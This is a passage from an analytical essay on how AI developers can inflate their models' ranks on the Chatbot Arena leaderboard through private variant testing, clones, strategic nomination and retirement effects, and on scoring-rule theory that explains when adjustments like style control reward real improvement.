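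A limit of three variants would reduce the gain from testing without removing it. With the same spread of 15 points and 3,000 votes, the best of three would keep a gain of about 12 points after fresh votes, compared with 28 for the best of 27. The limit that Singh and colleagues suggest, as an example, applies to variants tested at the same time, so a developer could test three, wait for the results and test three more. It could also use a reward model to choose the three most promising candidates before submitting any to Arena.

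Publishing every score would be harder to get around, and it would help readers interpret the top model's result. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) asks for a footnote beside the top model giving the number of variants its developer tested and the scores of the unreleased ones. If all the variants did well, the developer probably has a strong family of models. If one did well and twenty did badly, readers have more reason to suspect a lucky pick or a style that happened to suit voters.

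Arena first responded that developers can't simply pick their highest test score to report, because it publishes a score only for the model they release. This answer disappointed Willison, because a developer can release whichever model scored highest. The Decoder also quotes Arena as calling it "a positive thing" if testing before release helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. That may justify private testing, but it doesn't justify keeping the number of tests secret.

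With full publication, developers might test less because rivals could see their failed experiments, and Arena's users would then have fewer of the unreleased models they enjoy trying. Arena could avoid most of this by publishing only the number of variants and the spread of their scores. Readers could then use the formulas above to estimate how much of a model's lead came from testing more variants.

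### Why the top score is too high anyway

Even if every developer submitted a single model and tested nothing in private, the leader's score would still tend to be too high. As with identical copies, the model that comes first among several of similar strength is likely to have had good luck. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

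The effect is strongest when scores are noisy, so models with few votes are more likely than others to appear at the very top or bottom. *Decision System Engineering* cites a similar pattern in Pennsylvania, where six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as their share would suggest. Averages vary more when they cover fewer pupils. New models on Arena often lead because they are better, but they also have fewer votes, so luck affects their scores more.

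*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate and remove this excess on benchmarks with fixed tasks. Its main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems. In February 2026, the benchmark's leaderboard ranked 173 entries on 500 tasks, with the top two tied at 79.2%.

The method repeatedly draws a random sample of the tasks, with replacement, and ranks the models on that sample alone. Each time, it records how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds the same model's score on all 500 tasks. The average difference shows how much the choice of tasks typically raises a winner's score. Because smaller samples are noisier, the researchers then scale the average down to match the full-size benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, they drew 268 tasks at a time, repeated this 5,000 times and multiplied the average by $\sqrt{268/500}$,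 or about 0.73.

Drawing fewer than 500 tasks is important because the observed gaps between close models are partly luck, and a full-sized sample would reproduce them too reliably. In a smaller sample, noise outweighs these gaps but not large ones, so close models swap ranks more like they would on a new set of tasks.

On SWE-bench Verified, the correction lowers the leaders' score by 0.9 percentage points to 78.3%. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025 were smaller than that. The largest correction, 3.9 points, was to the leader's score on a section of only 50 tasks in another benchmark, LiveBench.

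Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's average error was 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 with it. In a simulation with known true scores, the correction reduced the winner's excess over its true score from 1.41 points to 0.21.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares several methods in randomised experiments, finds that the winner's score is most inflated when the leading options are nearly tied and the samples are small. An aggressive correction may push the score too low under the same conditions. When one option is clearly ahead, it is often better to leave its score uncorrected.

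The same random samples can show how uncertain a model's rank is. For each model, Xu and colleagues report the range of ranks it holds in the middle 80% of samples. They then group models into tiers by going down the list from the top and adding each model to the current tier as long as all the ranges in that tier share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, the top two models both have ranges from first to sixth, and the first tier contains 13 models whose ranges all include sixth.

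The benchmark has too few tasks to reliably separate models in the same tier, so they may still differ in quality. The leading tier grows from 13 models to 24 if one is more cautious and uses ranges that cover 95% of the samples instead of 80%. Arena's rank spreads serve a similar purpose, but they don't change the leader's score.

Xu and colleagues did not test their method on Arena. It would need some changes there because their benchmarks give every model the same tasks, whereas Arena's models answer different questions against different opponents. An operator would have to resample battles and recalculate all the scores each time. A simpler, rough estimate is that if the three leading models were equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the top score would be about 4 points too high on average.

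No such method can correct for variants that a developer keeps secret, and Xu and colleagues list selective reporting among the biases their method doesn't cover. A calculation based on the public list treats the best of 27 variants as a single entry. If Arena published all 27 scores, the calculation could account for them. In the earlier example, it should then remove about 5 of the chosen variant's 33 extra points and leave the 28 that reflect what voters like.

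## Entering several versions of a model

Publishing every test score would let readers see how many variants a developer had tried, but developers could still gain by entering many models on the public list. A developer with several similar models is more likely to have one near the top by luck, and most of the attention goes to a developer's best model.

Similar models from the same developer are common on Arena. In the ranking Arena published on 22 November 2026, Anthropic's models held every place from fifth to tenth.

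Some entries are even more closely related. According to Arena's changelog, the text leaderboard gained four dated versions of Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 between November 2025 and January 2026 and, in July 2026, two versions of Claude Opus 5 that differ in reasoning effort. Buyers want to know whether a new version is better or whether extra reasoning is worth paying for, so these entries don't show that anyone was trying to manipulate the ranking.

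### What a second copy adds

A clone is a copy or near-copy of a model that a developer enters as a separate competitor. Hays and colleagues worked out when clones pay, using assumptions that favour Arena. Their voters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so each model has one true strength and the only problem is the limited number of votes. (Voters with differing tastes can make clones a problem even with unlimited votes.)

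A clone collects its own sample of votes, which gives its developer another chance at a high score. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. The clone also competes against everyone else's models, and these extra battles slightly change all the estimated scores. This new-competitor effect can help or hurt the developer.

The lottery-ticket effect is easiest to see when all models are equally good. With $n$ developers and one model each, every developer has a $1/n$ chance of coming first. If one of them enters $k$ copies, it owns $k$ of the $k+n-1$ entries, so its chance becomes

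$$\frac{k}{k+n-1}$$

If one of ten developers enters five copies of its model and the others enter one each, it comes first 5/14 of the time, or 36%, instead of 10%. Each of its nine rivals drops to 1/14, or 7%. With nine copies, the developer would come first half the time. If all ten developers entered five copies, each would again come first 10% of the time, but the same votes would be spread over fifty entries instead of ten, making every confidence interval about 2.2 times as wide.

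New votes remove this advantage after a private test, but not when all the copies stay on the public list, because readers then see whichever copy is ahead at the time. With two copies, the higher score is still about 1.4 points too high on average when each has 20,000 votes.

The new-competitor effect is harder to calculate because each new battle affects the whole set of scores. Hays and colleagues prove that adding one model changes any other model's chance of coming first by at most

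$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{m}}+\frac{C_m}{\sqrt{s}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of models and $s$ is the number of votes for each pair. The effect is therefore small on a list with many models and enough votes. The proof doesn't give values for $C$ and $C_m$, so we can't use it to calculate how many votes Arena would need.

Their main theorem combines the two effects. With enough models and enough votes per pair, adding a copy of a model always raises its developer's expected payoff if two conditions hold on lists that matter enough to the developer, such as the list of open-weight models. First, the model must have a real chance of coming first, because otherwise its copy would have no real chance either. Second, there must be a real chance that none of the developer's models comes first, because a developer that is certain to win has nothing to gain from another copy.

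The theorem requires enough votes to make the new-competitor effect negligible, so that it can't cancel out the benefit of the extra chance. But clones also profit from a shortage of votes, because more votes settle the order of most models and leave fewer that meet the two conditions. With unlimited votes, only exact ties would remain uncertain.

To estimate how much clones might improve a model's rank in practice, Hays and colleagues treated Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. They simulated new votes for every pair, added one to five clones of a model, and recorded the rank of the best copy. Some models rose seven or more places with a single clone. Further clones raised them higher, though each added a little less than the one before.

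The gains were largest on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, which averaged fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. They were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which has more votes per pair. The models that gained most had many close competitors just above them. The top models gained almost nothing, partly because a model that never ranks below third can rise by two places at most. Clones therefore seem more useful for passing close competitors on a specialised leaderboard than for taking first place on the main one.

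The simulation may slightly understate the gains. Published scores include sampling error, which spreads them out, so the models' true strengths are probably closer together than the simulation assumed. If so, a few lucky points would move a model past more competitors than in the simulation.

### Asking developers to rank their own models

An operator could try to ban clones, but it would have trouble recognising them because it usually can't inspect a proprietary model's weights, and a developer could change a copy slightly to make it look new. Hays and colleagues propose a method, You-Rank-We-Rank, that works without identifying clones.

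Each developer submits a ranking of its own models before the votes come in. The operator then estimates scores from the votes as usual. Finally, it lowers any score that is higher than the score of a model its developer placed above it. In symbols, if $\hat R_j$ is the estimated score of model $j$, its corrected score is

$$\check R_j=\min\{\hat R_i : \text{the developer placed } i \text{ above } j,\ \text{or } i=j\}$$

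For example, a developer might rank four models from large to tiny:

| Developer's order | Estimated score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Large | 1,490 | 1,490 |
| 2. Medium | 1,502 | 1,490 |
| 3. Small | 1,480 | 1,480 |
| 4. Tiny | 1,485 | 1,480 |

Medium did better than Large in the votes, but its developer had ranked it second, behind Large, so it can't score more than Large's 1,490. Tiny drops to Small's score for the same reason. When two of a developer's models have equal scores, the operator lists them in the developer's order.

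This removes the benefit of an extra copy. Suppose two identical copies receive estimates of 1,500 and 1,510. Under Arena's method, the developer's best score is 1,510 whichever copy receives it. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, the developer has to name its first copy in advance. That copy is equally likely to get 1,510, which stands, or 1,500, in which case the second copy's score drops to 1,500 as well. The developer's best score is 1,505 on average, the same as for a single copy. In the example with ten developers, the one with five copies would win only when its first copy beat all nine rivals, so its chance of winning would return to about one in ten.

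Using the minimum rather than an average is important. Hays and colleagues compare their method with an experiment at ICML, a machine learning conference, that asked authors to rank their own papers and averaged scores that contradicted those rankings. With the two copies above, averaging would give a best score of 1,510 half the time and 1,505 the other half, so the developer would keep half the benefit of cloning.

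Hays and colleagues prove that You-Rank-We-Rank is approximately clone-proof. A developer can gain only a small amount by doing anything other than entering each distinct model once, whatever ranking it submits and whatever other developers do. The possible gain approaches zero as the numbers of models and votes grow, but it isn't exactly zero because a clone still has the new-competitor effect. In their simulations, clones gained almost nothing on average, though a few models in the middle of the list still rose by about two places.

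If developers rank their models correctly, the method also never increases the largest error in any score, but it can make individual scores less accurate. The correction can only lower scores, so a model with an accurate score may lose points because a slightly better model from the same developer scored too low by chance. If two distinct models are almost equally good and each has 3,000 votes, the one its developer ranks second will score about 4 points too low on average.

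A developer can sometimes avoid this loss by submitting a false ranking. Suppose its best model is closed, with a true score of 1,480, and its open-weight model has a true score of 1,475. Neither can win the main list, but the open model could come first among open models, where its strongest rival has 1,470. If the developer ranks its models honestly and the closed one happens to get 1,465, the open one drops to 1,465 too and loses to its rival. Ranking the open model first prevents this, though the closed model may lose a few points.

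With enough votes, bad luck of this size becomes rare and an honest ranking is close to optimal. But Hays and colleagues acknowledge that this is also when cloning does the least harm and the method is least needed. They propose two variants for the harder cases.

The first variant follows the developer's ranking only where two models' confidence intervals overlap, which means the votes leave their order uncertain. If Large and Medium had intervals of ±10, Medium would still drop to 1,490. With intervals of ±5, they would not overlap, and Medium would keep its 1,502. Given enough votes, this variant finds the correct order even if developers submit false or mistaken rankings. The intervals have to be wide enough to contain every model's true score at once, and the small chance that they don't slightly weakens the protection against clones.

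The second variant applies the correction separately on each list. On the list of open models, a closed model could no longer lower an open one's position, so the developer in the example would have no reason to lie. Hays and colleagues prove that ranking honestly is then the developer's best choice with any number of votes, provided it enters each model once. However, the operator has to publish a separate list for each group of models that buyers care about. Two models could appear in a different order on different lists, which might confuse readers.

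Developers may also make honest mistakes about which of their models voters will prefer. They could check through private testing, as long as the operator doesn't reuse the test votes for the public score. The method seems to tolerate many mistakes. When Hays and colleagues added random errors to the developers' rankings, the final list was usually still closer to the true order than the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking. It was further from the true order only when the number of wrongly ordered pairs was about as large as the number of models.

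A more serious problem is that developers don't enter all their models at once. A developer could enter a clone, wait for its score, and then enter another clone and rank it above the first. It could repeat this until a clone got a high score by luck, because the correction never lowers the developer's top-ranked model. Hays and colleagues leave this problem to future work. It would matter on Arena, which adds new models almost every week. The operator couldn't simply forbid developers from ranking new entries first, since a developer's newest model is often its best.

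### Adding models that hurt a rival

A developer could also benefit from entering a model that has no chance of a high score. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) call this strategic nomination. To help model A overtake model B, someone enters copies of a third model, C, that loses more often to A than to B.

This works because Bradley-Terry scores are related to the Borda count, an old election method in which each voter ranks all the candidates and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it. The equivalent of a candidate's points on a leaderboard is a model's total wins against all the others. Earlier researchers proved that if every pair of models has the same number of battles, Bradley-Terry scores rank the models by total wins.

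In the proof, fitting the scores makes each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Against the same opponents, a model with a higher score has more predicted wins, so a model with more actual wins must have a higher score. Arena weights votes so that each pair of models counts about equally, and the result should therefore hold approximately there too.

Entering a copy of a model can reverse the order of models on a leaderboard. Suppose each pair of models has 100 battles. B beats A by 55 to 45, A beats C by 68 to 32, and B beats C by 62 to 38.

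| | A's wins | B's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Head to head | 45 | 55 |
| Against C | 68 | 62 |
| Total | 113 | 117 |
| Against a copy of C | 68 | 62 |
| New total | 181 | 179 |

B leads at first. After someone adds one copy of C with the same results, A leads, although the direct votes between A and B have not changed and still favor B.

If the Bradley-Terry model described voters perfectly and votes were unlimited, strategic nomination couldn't work, because the stronger AI model would do better against every opponent. It depends on win rates that differ from Bradley-Terry's predictions, either because some AI models do unusually well against particular rivals or because of chance.

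Fleisig and colleagues tested the strategy on a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. For each model, they looked for the model whose copies would raise its rank the most, then added up to ten of those copies. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to fourth. Most gains were between one and seven places, and the average was 2.7. As with clones, the easiest models to move up were those just below a cluster of models with similar scores.

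These figures probably overstate what a developer could achieve. The researchers gave each copy the same battle results as the original, including any lucky wins and losses. Each pair had about 70 votes on average, so a win rate could easily be off by six percentage points, as large as the difference that reversed the order in the example. Real copies would collect new votes, so the same luck would not repeat ten times. The researchers also knew all the results before choosing which model to copy.

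A larger leaderboard is harder to influence, but only in proportion to its size. The researchers expect the strategy to work best on leaderboards with around 100,000 votes, such as those for code and search. The main text leaderboard now has over nine million. Arena's current policy also limits the public list to "first-party foundation models", a condition missing from the April 2026 version. The condition seems to rule out entering copies of another company's model, but a developer could still enter several weak models of its own.

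Models can affect each other's ranks without anyone planning it. When Fleisig and colleagues removed whole families of models from the data, the remaining models moved by up to four places relative to one another. Removing the Claude models had the largest effect, probably because the strongest of them had taken part in 14,000 battles, more than any other model. Removing the same number of battles at random would cause some of this movement, but not all of it.

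You-Rank-We-Rank would not reliably prevent strategic nomination. It limits the scores of a developer's lower-ranked models, but copies of C help A even if the copies score poorly. Its guarantee also assumes that votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, and strategic nomination exploits cases where they don't.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest limiting how many similar models a developer can enter at once, or giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models. Their version of the second idea first ranks the models by how they do head to head. If a model has rank $r$ in that list, each of its wins then gets the weight

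$$w=(1-\beta)+\frac{\beta}{r}$$

With $\beta=0$, every win counts equally, as it does now. With $\beta=0.75$, a win by the first model counts fully and a win by the tenth counts about a third as much. This adjustment reduced the largest gain from strategic nomination from 15 places to eight. The average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the adjustment limits extreme jumps but not the smaller ones that matter near the top. It also changes the ranking when nobody is manipulating it, and it favors models that are already doing well.

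The idea comes from elections that use a similar rule, the Borda count. The Pacific island nations of Kiribati and Nauru have both used forms of it. Studies that Fleisig and colleagues cite found strategic nomination in both countries, but it seemed far less effective in Nauru, where each voter's first choice gets 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on.

Outsiders can also try to change a model's rank by voting dishonestly. Since September 2025, Arena has filtered out users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

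### When models leave

Removing a model can change the order of the others too. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, deleted all the votes involving one model from a set of about 57,000 Arena votes on 64 models. This removed only 6.2% of the votes, but 28 other models changed rank, by up to ten places, and there were five changes to the membership of the top ten. The researchers chose the model whose removal they expected to have the most influence, so removing a typical model would have less effect.

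Retiring a model from battles is a milder step, because its old votes still count, but it can still distort the ranking if users later start asking different kinds of questions. Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. The first 1,000 battles came mostly from one task, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the other. The models had different strengths, so B, for example, beat D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second.

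When all four models stayed for the whole simulation, the scores reflected their performance on both tasks. When D retired after the first 1,000 battles, B and C ended up ranked too high, and A and D too low.

B benefited because it kept its easy wins against D and never faced D on the second task. If the two had met equally often on both tasks, B would have won 55% of their battles, a lead of 35 points. A record from the first task alone would show B winning 90%, a lead of 382 points. Because the Bradley-Terry model fits all the scores together, an error this large also affects the models that D never met again.

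Arena can't correct this by weighting votes, because a retired model receives no new votes to weight. Arena therefore can't keep its policy's promise of unbiased scores for the current mix of questions.

The simulation exaggerates the likely size of the effect. Few real models would go from winning 90% of their battles against an opponent to winning 20%, and a model on Arena has far more than three opponents. But both conditions behind the result occur on Arena. The mix of questions has changed over the years. Singh and colleagues also report that by April 2025, 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models had almost stopped appearing in battles.

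At the time, Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" more than three companies offered better models at the same or a lower price. Singh and colleagues objected that nobody could check whether Arena was following this rule. Arena didn't define a series or say whether one condition was enough, and a model's price can depend on which company hosts it. In its reply, Arena promised to clarify the rules and mark retired models.

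Arena has kept the second promise better than the first. It now lists retired models publicly, but its current policy only gives examples of why it might retire a model and no longer mentions 3,000 votes or three companies. Developers can therefore see which models Arena has retired but can't predict when it will retire theirs.

Retiring older versions limits how many near-copies of a model compete at the same time. However, a retired copy that scored well by luck keeps that advantage, because it receives no new votes to dilute it. Developers also have some influence over which copies remain, because they can withdraw the less successful ones after the required 30 days.

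Singh and colleagues suggest retiring equal shares of each type of model by removing the lowest 30% of each once their scores have settled. This would be more predictable and would keep strong models of every type in battles, but the old results of retired models would still affect the ranking. An operator could solve this by occasionally bringing retired models back to answer current questions, if they are still available.

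A leaderboard could also leave out old votes. Arena did this in July 2026 for Claude Fable 5, when it counted only votes cast since the start of that month in the model's scores on four leaderboards. It gave no reason. Leaving out old votes makes scores more current but less precise. A model that loses half its votes has a confidence interval about 1.4 times as wide, which makes entering a clone more worthwhile.

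## When a scoring rule rewards improvement rather than appearance

Even if Arena had unlimited votes and each developer entered only one model, developers would still have to choose between making answers better and making them look better. A developer tends to work on whatever raises its score with the least effort, so the choice depends partly on the scoring rule. Schools, banks and employers face the same problem, and computer scientists and economists have learned a lot about which rules lead people to improve. Most of this theory concerns one person without rivals responding to a rule, but it explains much of what an adjustment like style control can and can't do.

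### A game in which the scorer moves first

The number of books in a child's home is closely correlated with success at school. If a school used it to select pupils, parents could fill an attic with unread books. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule $f$ that gives each applicant +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant then changes an applicant's features from $x$ to the $y$ that maximises

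$$f(y)-c(x,y)$$

where $c(x,y)$ is the cost of the change. Jury's payoff is the share of applicants who get the decision that their original features deserved. Turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2, so Contestant makes any change that achieves this for less than 2.

Because Jury moves first, it can choose a rule that allows for the response. Suppose a school wants only families with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.05. Families will then buy up to 39 books to get a place, but not 40. If the school sets the bar at 140, a family with 101 books will buy 39 more and get in, while a family with 100 won't buy the 40 it would need. Every decision is correct, but some deserving families have to buy books only to reach the bar.

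The main theorem covers "separable" costs, which have the form $c(x,y)=\max\{0,\,c_2(y)-c_1(x)\}$. The price of books is separable because a family pays only for the difference between what it has and what it needs. Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can learn a rule from labelled examples whose accuracy is, with high probability, as close as Jury likes to the best achievable. The rule accepts applicants whose features would be costly enough to acquire. If costs are linear, it weights each feature in proportion to the cost of changing it.

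They tried this on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer could easily change the number of words but would lose revenue by removing a link. Their algorithm beat a standard classifier once they simulated even a small amount of gaming, including when it was partly wrong about how burdensome each change would be for spammers.

Without separable costs, getting close to the best rule becomes NP-hard, even if Jury knows the correct decision for every applicant. Specifically, it is NP-hard to come within $1/|X|^{\eta}$ of the best accuracy for a population of size $|X|$ and any constant $\eta>0$. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a locally optimal rule unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal.

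Arena also moves first, by publishing its method before developers respond. The theorem suggests giving the most weight to features that are hard to fake, so correct answers to difficult questions should count for more than bold text. But Arena would have to know how hard each change is for a developer to make. The game also treats every change as gaming because Jury cares only about the original features, whereas a leaderboard operator wants developers to improve their models.

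### Which kinds of work a score can encourage

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, allow for good and bad kinds of effort. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions, and the evaluator sees only the resulting features. If $x_j$ is the effort spent on action $j$, feature $i$ has the value

$$F_i=f_i\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ji}\,x_j\Big)$$

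where $\alpha_{ji}$ is how much action $j$ contributes to feature $i$, and $f_i$ increases with constant or diminishing returns. The evaluator publishes a monotone rule, meaning one that never gives a lower score for higher features.

Their main example is a student who can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If the teacher counted only the test, the student would cheat. If both count equally, studying is best, because it adds 4 points an hour, compared with 3 for cheating or copying. Matching an hour of study would take 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying. If studying added only 1 point to each, matching it would take only 40 minutes, 20 of each. No monotone rule, meaning one that never lowers the grade when a score rises, could then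 persuade the student to study.

To apply the same test in general, let $\kappa_j$ be the least effort, on any mix of actions, that produces at least as much of every feature as one unit of action $j$. If $\kappa_j<1$, no monotone rule can induce any effort on $j$. If $\kappa_j=1$, some weighted sum of the features will induce the agent to put its whole effort budget into $j$. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove more generally that if any monotone rule can induce a given division of effort, a weighted sum can too, and that an efficient algorithm finds the weights or shows that none exist. Finding the best division for some broader goal can still be NP-hard, unless the evaluator accepts only a few kinds of action.

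A leaderboard that counts only votes has a single feature, so $\kappa_j$ is less than 1 for every action except the one that wins the most votes per hour of work. If that action is styling, no increasing function of the vote score will get developers to check facts instead. Showing tiers instead of scores wouldn't change this.

A leaderboard could also test models on questions with known answers, and this second measure could help even if it was imperfect. Work on accuracy might raise both the votes and the test score, while styling raised only the votes and drilling on the test format raised only the test score. A developer might then choose accuracy even if it was not the fastest way to raise either number. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a restaurant on a review site. It could pay for good reviews to raise its rating or pay people to check in to raise its visitor numbers, but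 serving better food could raise both.

Developers would neglect accuracy less completely than the model implies. It assumes that the relative return to each kind of effort stays the same, but a developer whose answers are already long and tidy has little to gain from making them longer or tidier. It also assumes that the evaluator knows how much each kind of effort contributes to each measure, which Arena can only guess.

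### Why the operator needs to know causes

An operator also has to decide which changes count as improvements. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a company that favours programmers who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better programmers, or good programmers may contribute more. Either would explain a correlation between contributing and skill, but applicants who contribute more because of the rule will become better at the job only in the first case.

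The paper defines the improvement that a rule $f$ produces as

$$I(f)=\mathbb{E}[\,Y\text{ after people respond to }f\,]-\mathbb{E}[\,Y\,]$$

where $Y$ is the quality that the scorer cares about. A rule encourages improvement if $I(f)$ is positive, and gaming otherwise.

The main theorem links designing such rules to discovering causes. Suppose we know which variables directly affect one another but not in which direction, and that people can always improve an outcome by changing one of its causes. If a method could always find a rule with $I(f)>0$, or correctly report that none exists, we could use it to find the direction of every link by solving one design problem per link. We generally can't determine these directions from observational data, so we generally can't design the rule from such data either. Miller and colleagues stress that good rules are still possible. Designers need some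 causal knowledge to find them, which they can get from experiments.

In one of the paper's examples, a scoring rule rewards only a symptom of quality and people still improve, because changing the symptom together with its cause takes less effort than changing the symptom alone. Dropping every symptom from a rule is therefore not a reliable shortcut. On a leaderboard, rewarding citations that support their claims might also lead to improvement if the easiest way to produce them is to do the research. If developers could produce convincing links more easily without doing the research, the same reward would encourage gaming.

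Votes alone can't show whether headings help readers or just appear more often in better answers, which is another reason to run the randomised trials of layout that LMSYS called for.

### Rewarding one task among several

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a related problem that arises when schools pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but miss curiosity and creative thinking, so a bonus for test scores may lead teachers to neglect what the tests miss.

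In their model, an employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of $a$ for each unit of measured performance. Task 1 (basic skills) is measured with some error, and task 2 (higher-order thinking) not at all. If the teacher does some of both, the best bonus is

$$a=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\left(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are how fast the marginal cost of each task rises as the teacher does more of it, and $C_{12}$ is how fast it rises as the teacher does more of the other task. The denominator accounts for the teacher's risk aversion, $r$, and the variance of the measurement error, $\sigma^2$.

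Suppose the measurement is perfect ($\sigma^2=0$), $C_{22}=2$ and $C_{12}=1$. If both tasks are worth 1, the best bonus is 0.5. If the unmeasured task is worth 2 instead, the best bonus is zero, even though the employer values basic skills and can measure them exactly. If work on one task makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the best bonus is greater than 1.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result, using the example of a home builder. The owner can measure whether the work is on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a careless job is worthless. If timeliness and care draw on the same limited attention, the best linear contract has no bonus, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. The result assumes the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide that work between timeliness and care as the owner asks.

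Leaderboards largely don't measure honesty. Developers have other reasons to work on it, such as keeping their customers, but the more a high rank is worth, the more staff and computing power they may move to winning votes. How much honesty suffers depends on how much the two goals conflict. Better search tools may help with both, but training a model to admit ignorance probably loses votes.

An employer can respond by reducing the bonus, but a leaderboard operator can't easily reduce the rewards of a high rank. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) note in *Leaderboard Incentives* that the designer doesn't control the attention and customers that a high rank brings. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one worker and harder-to-measure tasks to another. That wouldn't work here either, since every answer has both style and content.

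### An illustration with two developers

A small invented example shows how much an adjustment can change. Suppose a leaderboard computes

$$\text{score}=\text{quality}+b\times\text{style}$$

and each point of score is worth 1 to a developer. In reality developers care about rank, which makes them respond to one another, but a fixed reward per point keeps the arithmetic simple. Style here does nothing for readers.

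Developer A starts with 15 more points of quality than developer B. Adding $q$ points of quality costs either of them $q^2/40$, so both add 20 points, beyond which another point would cost more than it is worth. Adding $s$ units of style costs A $s^2/80$ but costs B only $s^2/240$, perhaps because B has more data on what voters like. A maximises $bs-s^2/80$ by choosing $s=40b$, which adds $40b^2$ points to its score. B chooses $s=120b$, which adds $120b^2$ points.

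| Weight on style, $b$ | A's points from style | B's points from style | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 30 | B wins by 5 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 | A wins by 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | A wins by 15 |

A's lead is $15-80b^2$, so B ranks first whenever $b$ is above about 0.43. Halving $b$ cuts the points from style to a quarter, because each unit of style counts for half as much and developers produce half as many units. An imperfect adjustment can therefore restore the right order.

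In this example, the adjustment corrects the ranking but doesn't make either model better, because both developers add 20 points of quality whatever $b$ is. That changes if the two kinds of work compete for the same staff. If we add a term $qs/400$ to B's costs, B adds only about 17 points of quality when $b=0.5$, but 20 when $b=0$.

### The strategic limits of style control

Arena's style control is meant to reduce $b$, but only for the features it measures. Suppose both developers can also make their answers more flattering, at the same costs as before and again with a weight of 0.5. B would then lead by 25 points with no adjustment, and would still lead by 5 after the effect of length and layout was removed. If the same staff work on both flattery and layout, developers will also put more work into flattery once layout no longer raises their scores.

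Style control seems to have a real weakness, since the experimental Llama 4 still came fifth under it. An operator can add terms for tone and emoji, but would find it much harder to count the ways a model can agree with a mistaken user or avoid saying "I don't know". The operator also can't add a term for every trait that wins votes, because that would remove the credit models get for accuracy.

Another limit comes from when the coefficients were estimated. LMSYS estimated the first ones from votes on answers that developers had produced before they knew about the adjustment. Suppose that, of the 43 points it found for an extra standard deviation of length, 20 came from a liking for length itself and 23 from the extra help that longer answers usually gave. Style control would then treat developers quite differently depending on how they changed the length of their answers:

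| Change in length (one standard deviation) | Effect on votes | Adjustment | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add padding | +20 | −43 | −23 |
| Add text with the usual amount of help | +43 | −43 | 0 |
| Cut padding and keep all the help | −20 | +43 | +23 |
| Add padding that voters like unusually well | +60 | −43 | +17 |

The first and third rows show that the adjustment would discourage ordinary padding and reward concise answers. In the last row, a developer could still gain by adding padding that voters like more than they liked the length of the old answers. Arena can re-estimate the coefficient from newer votes, but it will still be an average over all models, so a developer whose padding appeals to voters more than average keeps part of the gain.

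The second row shows a disadvantage for readers, because a developer that makes its answers longer and more helpful in the usual proportion gains nothing. In the example with two developers, suppose that style helps readers, for instance by making a legal deadline easy to find, and that the original weight of 0.5 reflects its value to them. B's model is then better by 5 points, but removing style from the score ranks A's model first. It also leaves neither developer with a reason to work on style, so A's users lose 10 points of value and B's lose 30.

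Whether style control encourages improvement therefore depends on how each feature affects readers, the causal question that Miller and colleagues identified. An operator could run experiments to find which features are useful, let those count toward the score, and remove the effect of the rest. Each feature would have to be tested separately, and probably for each kind of question, because a table that clarifies a price comparison may only clutter advice about a quarrel.

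### Keeping the rule secret

An operator might try hiding the scoring rule so that developers can't adapt to it. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because information leaks and outsiders can learn the rule from its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy gives insiders an advantage over outsiders. On Arena, the insiders would be developers that test many private variants. A company with 27 private scores could learn far more about a hidden weight on length than a small developer with one model could.

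A rule can also become less accurate when people only partly know it. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) consider a bank that designs its rule for strategic applicants but keeps it secret, so applicants have to infer it from other people's results. They define the "price of opacity" as the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the true rule.

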